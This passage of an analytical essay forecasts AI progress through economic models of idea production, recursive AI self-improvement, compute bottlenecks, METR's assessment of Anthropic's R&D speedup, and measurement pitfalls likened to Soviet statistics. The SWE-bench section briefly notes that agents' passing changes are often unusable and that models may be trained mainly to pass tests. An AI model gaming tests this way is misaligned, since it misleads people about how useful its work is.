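Reinforcement learning weakens the argument more, because it rewards a model for succeeding, whether or not it imitates anyone. Go provides an unusually clean comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network to imitate expert moves and another, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself. The first network predicted human experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

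Ord accepts this, writing that RL can carry a system through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve". But he objects that RL produces narrow skills. DeepMind had hoped that training its system on one Atari game would help it learn others, but the training usually made learning another game harder. A program that played Go at a superhuman level could not even play noughts and crosses.

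Ord attributes this to how little information RL provides. For most of pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In RL on a long reasoning problem, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit. When the model already succeeds 99% of the time, each attempt provides only 0.08 bits, so training a model to be highly reliable is especially slow. He infers that RL will improve the skills developers choose to train, with fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with bigger pretraining runs.

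As he acknowledges, the amount of information is an imperfect guide to its value. Much web text is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful. Developers can also give partial credit. And a proof checker can verify a model's proof of something nobody had proved before, which existing text could not do.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Ord counts such successes as big wins for RL but points out that developers chose mathematics and software engineering for extra training, so his objection is about breadth. A narrow system can still surpass the best people at the task it was trained on, as AlphaGo Zero did. The catch-up argument gives little reason to expect progress to slow near the top of the human range on tasks where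 a computer can check the results.

### Work that is hard to check

Mathematics suits RL because a computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably score a business strategy or advice to a worried patient. Developers train models for such work using people's judgements, or other models that apply criteria people wrote. Human ability then limits training again, though less tightly than when models imitate human work, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could produce.

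OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) gives some evidence on this. It uses a model to score responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models wrote better ones, but those who saw answers from its April 2025 models could not improve on them. Physicians therefore had little to add to the newer models' answers on this task, though a test based on physicians' criteria can't measure whether advice is better than the criteria require.

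OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers a wider range of work, including legal documents, engineering designs and nursing plans. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as good as or better than the human in 39% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December. This is rapid progress through the middle of the professional range, on work that a computer could not just mark right or wrong. It is weaker evidence about the top of the range, because each comparison was with one competent professional instead of the best in the field. The tasks also came with clear instructions, which removes much of the difficulty of many jobs.

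An expert can judge the work in both tests soon after it is finished. A company's strategy or a research programme may take years to succeed or fail, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on month-long projects might get one bit of feedback a month. Models could still improve at long projects by reading about them or by transferring skills from shorter tasks. The catch-up argument remains most plausible for this kind of work, where feedback is slow and human examples are the main guide, but there is little direct evidence for or against it so far.

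### One laboratory catching up with another

An AI laboratory can also catch up with a rival, which differs from a model catching up with people. The leading laboratory keeps improving, as the United States did while Japan was copying it. Followers can learn from its published methods, hire its staff or train their own models on its models' answers.

Suppose a follower is one year behind, discovers nothing itself and has a c of 2 per year. Under the equation, it would at first grow twice as fast as the leader. That advantage shrinks with the gap, so after a year the follower would still be about seven months behind, whereas extending the two initial trends would put it level with the leader. The gap would eventually settle at six months. To catch up completely, the follower would have to make discoveries as fast as the leader.

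Applying MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress to the frontier would be the same mistake as using Japan's growth in the 1960s to forecast growth in the world's richest country. Rapid copying between laboratories also doesn't show that models will slow down near human level. Other laboratories' models can still learn from a model that has surpassed the best people, so followers could keep catching up quickly even after they had little left to learn from human text.

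## AI systems that do AI research

In Fel'dman's model of the Soviet economy, machines built more machines, but people still had to design them. AI models now write code and run experiments for the companies that train them, so AI progress adds to the research effort behind further progress. If this feedback is strong enough, AI progress could speed up at the stage where the Soviet and Japanese cases suggest it would slow down.

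### The law of idea production

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology (here, algorithmic efficiency), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues used the same formula to forecast time horizons, with compute for experiments as the research effort. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

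With fixed effort, progress slows. The formula then gives

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency starts out growing at a threefold-a-year pace, so g is 1.10. Five years later it has risen 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold if the pace had held. To keep growth steady, effort has to keep growing too, and efficiency growth then settles at r times the growth of effort.

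AI researchers could supply that growing effort. If a better algorithm halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Suppose AI does all the research, so that effort is proportional to A. Replacing I with A in the formula gives

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if r is above 1, which means λ is larger than β, and slows if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant without any more people or chips.

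The difference between the two cases can take a long time to show. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the one before. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer. Efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles in the first case or halves in the second. In the first case, if the initial doubling takes a year, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 15 years. Real software could not do that, so the acceleration would have to end at some limit the formula leaves out.

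### Falling research productivity and estimates of r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth with the number of researchers producing it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any rise in growth. The economists also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

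These results show that β is positive, but r can still be above 1. Chip density grew about 35% a year in logs while research effort grew about 7%, which implies an r of about 5. If better chips had led to a proportional increase in chip designers, chip progress would have accelerated. For the whole economy, productivity growth of 1% to 1.5% a year and effort growth of about 4% imply an r of only about 0.3. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided the amount of work grows fast enough.

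The estimates for software cluster around the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several and adds a new one.

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
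| Language models, mainly the compute needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one range lies wholly above 1. The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate, which divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in logs by laboratory staff growth of 0.86. All the uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore carries over to this estimate. Using the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would raise r to about 2.1, while using the 1.57-fold gain from Patel and Han's small models would lower it to about 0.5.

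Research effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues explain that a researcher studying chess software could count only the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count grows much faster, so it gives a lower r. They also found that the formula often fit the data no better with a measure of effort than when it assumed effort had no effect. An estimate that counts staff but not the computers they use overstates the staff's contribution, because some of the progress came from more computing.

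### Whether more researchers would need more chips

That omission matters most for AI. Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast that automated researchers would add nothing without more chips for experiments. Whether that assumption is true depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of research compute and labour, as Weitzman did for Soviet industry with capital and labour. But labour was the scarce input in the Soviet Union, whereas an AI developer could soon have almost unlimited labour and too little compute.

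The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises while research compute stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weights and start at 1. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions for a lasting acceleration in the notation used here.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times the researchers | Condition for lasting acceleration |
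|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | r above 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | r above 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 1.59 | β below 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | β below 0 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.4, Weitzman's figure for Soviet industry, adding researchers could raise effort no more than 1.59-fold. Progress would speed up once and then slow as ideas became harder to find. Only a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find, could prevent the slowdown, and Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

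At an elasticity of 1, the condition is that r times labour's weight exceeds 1. The table's weight of a half may be too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of a third, r would have to exceed 3, and none of the central estimates above is that high.

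To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. A company that minimises its costs will choose inputs so that

ln(research compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and the company responds by using 10% more of it per researcher, σ is about 1. They fitted this to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got 2.58. On that estimate, researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

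In their other version, they assume that a developer needs experiments close in size to its largest models. The input is therefore the number of such experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. They estimate σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

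The same history can support both answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff uses 380 times as much of it for research. Measured in raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58. But suppose the company's largest training run also becomes 380 times bigger. Its compute then covers the same number of full-size experiments as before, and each costs 38 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The company still runs as many of them per researcher despite the higher price, so measured in full-size experiments, the elasticity is 0.

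The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they warn that it could badly distort the second result. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption. The error would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

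Economists could not settle the Soviet elasticity of substitution even with decades of data. Whitfill and Wu had a much shorter record, in which compute got cheaper and models got bigger at the same time. Experiments in which a company gave some teams more compute and others more staff would help a great deal, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

The shortage of chips for research would ease if AI systems became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, because each chip would then support more useful experiments. But these systems also use chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

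If research labor and compute were poor substitutes, AI could still progress while developers kept buying chips, but growth in research effort would depend on growth in compute, as Soviet output came to depend on growth in the workforce. Unlike the Soviet Union, which could not manufacture workers, a developer can use revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model, though they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

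### Models of self-improvement from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI capabilities would keep accelerating without more compute or people. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1: the return to research effort, the effect of better models on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on models.

They use 1 for the first quantity because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For the third, they estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must then at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point.

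They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the effect would already be 17% per point, above the threshold. They think the effect has been rising, so their result describes the average over the past two years better than the current effect.

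Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short note on the same work. They say no proposed bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any feedback from models to research and others only for research without humans.

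An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the run would still cost half as much as before. Progress would look fast for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, its speed can at most double. And Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some better algorithms might help little until developers can use them in larger training runs.

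Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement that the simple law combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the developer spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

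Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table of estimates, and the capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations is more robust. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a lasting acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. So the argument about self-improvement depends heavily on the disputed size of the AI residual.

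The model leaves out compute for experiments, and the need for that compute is the main objection to a software-only acceleration. Its high capability return also depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Tadepalli estimates the mix of task lengths from 96 tasks that skilled people had timed. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

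### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

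The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

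METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. If the pace of progress doubled, this estimate implies that it would have risen about 20% without AI, and that AI made it roughly two-thirds faster than that. This is much less than the fourfold productivity gain staff had reported. Staff may have overestimated the gain, experiments and other limits may have kept part of it from speeding up progress, or both.

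METR did, however, rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic's acceleration therefore differs from the early Soviet one, when the state was raising the investment rate. The other one-time gain already suggested for Anthropic, the late arrival of reasoning models, could still be a cause. METR's comparison starts in October 2025, close to when nostalgebraist saw the company's scores turn upwards. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, so the date of the break alone is poor evidence for self-improvement.

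Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Its staff also disagreed about what the evidence meant. The conclusion therefore rests on the judgement of a few people who saw the data.

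The well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up progress on these tasks first, because finding better algorithms is itself a task that computers can often check. As with reinforcement learning, progress could be slower on work that is hard to check.

Even a true doubling would not show that r is above 1. In the idea-production law, whatever the value of r, growth doubles if a company adopts AI tools that raise its research effort enough. If r is below 1, growth then gradually falls back unless something else raises effort again. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, METR would need to see growth keep rising as models improved, with compute and staff held constant or their contribution subtracted. One year of faster growth at a company still buying chips is not enough evidence. But METR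 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and its staff had far better access to the evidence than the researchers who built the models.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it estimated a speedup of just under two times and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low,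 but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic's researchers sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated each category. The company published the overall shares but not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't apply different standards or see which kinds of research people still led.

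The 26% is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that work without taking any staff time and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, the company would get about 1.35 times as much work done. Claude's help with work that people still led would raise that figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

The estimate also offers a rough check on Tadepalli's model. With time horizons doubling every 131 days, the model implies the share of work needing people should have fallen from about 99% in February to about 28% in August. By Anthropic's count, people still led 74% of the work. The two measures differ, since Claude may be able to do tasks that people still choose to lead. Even so, the gap suggests that longer time horizons lead to automated research more slowly than the model assumes.

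Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output under standard economic assumptions. For example, if output is a Cobb-Douglas function of coding and other work, with equal weights, eight times the code multiplies output by 2.8. If researchers and compute combine in the same way and compute stays fixed, total research effort rises only about 1.7-fold. The company's overall progress can therefore increase by less than its researchers' output.

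Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, which is doubtful when AI makes code take very little effort to write. One commenter on the note said their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagreed about the assumptions.

METR (May 2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

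### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, lets outsiders follow one kind of AI research in full. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips, and each record comes with its code. They cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes by late 2025. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* sorts the contributions into those made by people and those made by AI agents, to find out what can be learned from public contests about the speed of AI research.

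The contest measures who finds improvements to a small, well-defined program. The evidence is openly available, but the task is far from the work of a leading laboratory. A trial lasts a few minutes and costs a dollar or two, so a shortage of compute hardly limits anyone. Success by AI agents would show that they can improve training methods when experiments are cheap, but it would not answer Whitfill and Wu's question. The improvements may also save much more or much less compute in a large model.

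Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest another reason to read such a record carefully. They compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. A better agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and progress then depends on people again until the next agent arrives. A run of AI records just after a model release could therefore be a one-time gain. Records that continued between releases would be better evidence of a lasting change in the rate of progress.

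## What growth figures and capability scores measure

A forecaster who extends a trend has to trust the measure used to plot it. According to official Soviet statistics, national income rose about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin estimated in the Moscow magazine *Novy Mir* that it had risen only six- or sevenfold. Over 57 years, the official figure implies growth of 8.2% a year, and their estimate implies about 3.3%.

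Western estimates mostly lay between the official growth figures and Khanin's estimates. The table compares both with the figures from Ofer's growth accounts. The official series leaves out most services, so the three do not cover exactly the same parts of the economy.

| Growth, % a year | Official | Ofer | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | about 10 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 1970–75 | about 6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
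| 1975–80 | about 4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 1980–85 | about 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Khanin's estimates aren't always the lowest, since his figure for the 1950s is higher than Ofer's. All three series show growth slowing, but by different amounts. Output doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in about 116 years at 0.6%.

### Tonnes, new products and hidden price rises

Soviet factories reported their output to the officials who set their targets and bonuses, so they had good reason to make whatever counted toward the plan. If targets were set in tonnes, the easiest way to meet them was to make heavy goods. Khrushchev complained that this led factories to make chandeliers as heavy as they could. The tonnage figures could be accurate and still overstate how much the country's useful output had grown.

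Targets in roubles caused a different problem, hidden inflation. The state rarely changed the price of an existing product, but a factory could alter the product slightly and ask for a higher price. Suppose a factory replaces a 1,000-rouble machine with one that costs 1,300 roubles and does 10% more work. Statisticians who treat the whole price difference as better quality record 30% more output per machine, when the true gain is 10%. If hidden inflation adds 3 percentage points a year to measured growth, after ten years output looks about a third larger than it is.

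Some errors were cruder. From 1933 the Soviet state estimated the grain harvest from crops standing in the fields, before losses in cutting, transport and storage. It claimed about 130 million tonnes for 1952. After Stalin's death, officials went back to counting grain in the barn and put the 1952 harvest at about 92 million tonnes.

If every factory overstates its output by 20% every year, the level is wrong but the growth rate is right. The economist Alec Nove called this the law of equal cheating. Growth figures are wrong when the exaggeration grows, as it does when prices keep rising. Exaggerated growth would help explain the contradiction Levy and Peart found in American textbooks, because the output ratio would not rise as fast as the growth rates implied.

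Bergson avoided many of these problems by rebuilding the Soviet accounts. He started from physical quantities of goods and valued them at prices adjusted for taxes and subsidies, which brought the prices closer to production costs. The CIA later used a similar method. Khanin thought Western economists still missed some of the hidden inflation, especially in machinery, where old and new models are hard to compare.

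### The Gerschenkron effect

Even with perfect data, the same quantities can give two very different growth rates. In a country that makes only grain and tractors, for example, tractors might be rare and expensive at first, then get cheaper as factories learn to mass-produce them.

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Grain, tonnes | 100 | 110 |
| Tractors | 10 | 50 |
| Price of a tonne of grain | 1 | 1 |
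| Price of a tractor | 10 | 2 |
| Output at first-year prices | 200 | 610 |
| Output at later prices | 120 | 210 |

Output has roughly tripled at first-year prices, or grown 11.8% a year, but at the later prices it has risen 75%, or 5.8% a year. First-year prices give the higher figure because they put the most weight on tractors, which the country learned to make in quantity. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who described it in a 1951 study of Soviet machinery.

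The real Soviet figures differed by about as much. Bergson calculated that output grew 11.9% a year from 1928 to 1937 at 1928 prices, but only 5.5% at 1937 prices. Both are valid measures of how much more the country produced, each using a different year's prices to value tractors relative to grain. Many statisticians now take a geometric average of the two, which gives 8.7% in the example.

The same problem arises in Korinek and McKelvey's growth accounts for the AI industry, because the price of an answer of a given quality fell so fast. AI output seems to grow enormously if an economist keeps valuing answers at the old price, but the same answers make up only a small share of the economy's output when valued at the new price.

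### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Capability scores weight their components, but not by price. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). If an old model and a new one were never scored on the same benchmark, a third model scored on benchmarks from both can link them.

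Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

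Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, the test of visual puzzles, the slope is 0.21 and the same improvement takes about 13 points. Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score implies:

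C = D + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI comes out at about 150, and so does one that scores 59% on WeirdML.

The formula also determines which improvements count as equal. On ARC-AGI, going from 98% to 99% adds about 3.3 ECI points, as much as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. This rule may be reasonable, but a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in step with the score.

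New benchmarks cause a problem similar to that of new Soviet products. Ho and colleagues thought their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet done well on them. If a test's difficulty is overestimated, a model that later does well on it may get too much credit. Epoch AI can correct such errors because it refits the whole index as results come in, but this also changes past scores.

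An overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. Which company leads therefore depends on the mix of tests, much as measured Soviet growth depended on the price of tractors.

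### What time horizons and loss measure

The time horizon has a more natural unit. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is a quarter as long. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or can do any job a person does in two hours.

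The time horizons METR reports depend on whom it times. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks taken from its own code. Dividing all the human times by ten would divide every horizon by ten but leave the doubling time unchanged. Nove's law applies here too, but it fails if the testers' disadvantage is larger on long tasks than on short ones.

Measuring tasks by human time is also like valuing output at early prices. A task that takes a person eight hours still counts as eight hours in the time horizon, even after AI can do it for a few cents.

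Pretraining loss has the clearest definition of the three measures, and it needs neither human testers nor a choice of exam questions. Pachocki argues that language models are essentially compressors of data, so progress in compression is the best guide to progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

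It isn't clear how large those improvements are. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not account for a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises from, say, 0.90 to 1.00 even though the model predicts the text just as well. That increase is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

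Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, a difficulty that *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) cites from Pachocki's own list. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.2, the same fall removed 21%. The paper adds that developers could game the measure if regulators set limits on it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but still have a high loss, because it would predict ordinary text badly.

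### One series of models on three scales

Whether AI shows diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure it. The table shows four hypothetical models, each trained with the same methods and ten times the compute of the one before. The loss figures use Lu's illustrative exponent, and the capability scores (C) use Ho and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of compute. The time horizons come from the formula Ho and colleagues used to convert capability scores, e^(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes. The first model's horizon is set at 10 minutes.

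| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Gain in capability score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 12 hours |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, but raises the capability score by the same amount. The horizon grows by 32 minutes, then 2.2 hours, then 9 hours. If compute grows at a steady rate, these models' progress over time slows down when measured by loss, follows a straight line when measured by capability score, and speeds up when measured by horizon.

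Whether returns diminish also depends on the horizontal scale. Ten times the compute makes the time horizon only about four times as long, so even the time horizon has diminishing returns per operation, though not per tenfold increase in compute. A writer who says that AI has or hasn't hit diminishing returns needs to specify which output and which input they mean.

Measuring AI progress in minutes of time horizon leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated the time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That 426-minute gain is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is about 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at one doubling every four months. The gain also looks modest on the ECI, since Epoch AI's rough conversion at the index's launch was 5 points per doubling.

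None of the three scales is the correct one. Economists can value a good by what people pay for it, though Soviet planners had made that mostly impossible. For AI, it helps to check whether systems with higher scores also do more useful work.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark tests AI agents on real problems in open-source programs. An agent changes the code to fix a problem, and the change passes if the program then passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR reported that the programs' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing changes written by recent agents.

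A 70% pass rate on the tests suggests that only about 35% of an agent's changes were ready to use. METR concludes only that a naive reading of the score exaggerates how useful agents are without more careful prompting or human feedback. Maintainers usually send a colleague's flawed code back with comments, and many of the rejected changes might need only small repairs.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the rejected share is changing, which one figure for recent agents can't show. If the share stays at half, the benchmark overstates the level of useful output but measures its proportional growth correctly. If developers have trained newer models mainly to pass tests, the share could be rising, and useful output would be growing more slowly than the score. The share could also be falling as models learn to write tidier code.

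The gap between test performance and usable work is probably larger where no program can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The usual time horizon is weak evidence of how well models do this kind of work, which includes choosing what research to do next.

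### How much a model may spend on a test

Some errors make AI models look weaker than they are, including one that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found. In most tests of AI agents, the evaluator stops a run once the agent has used a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares results under different token limits.

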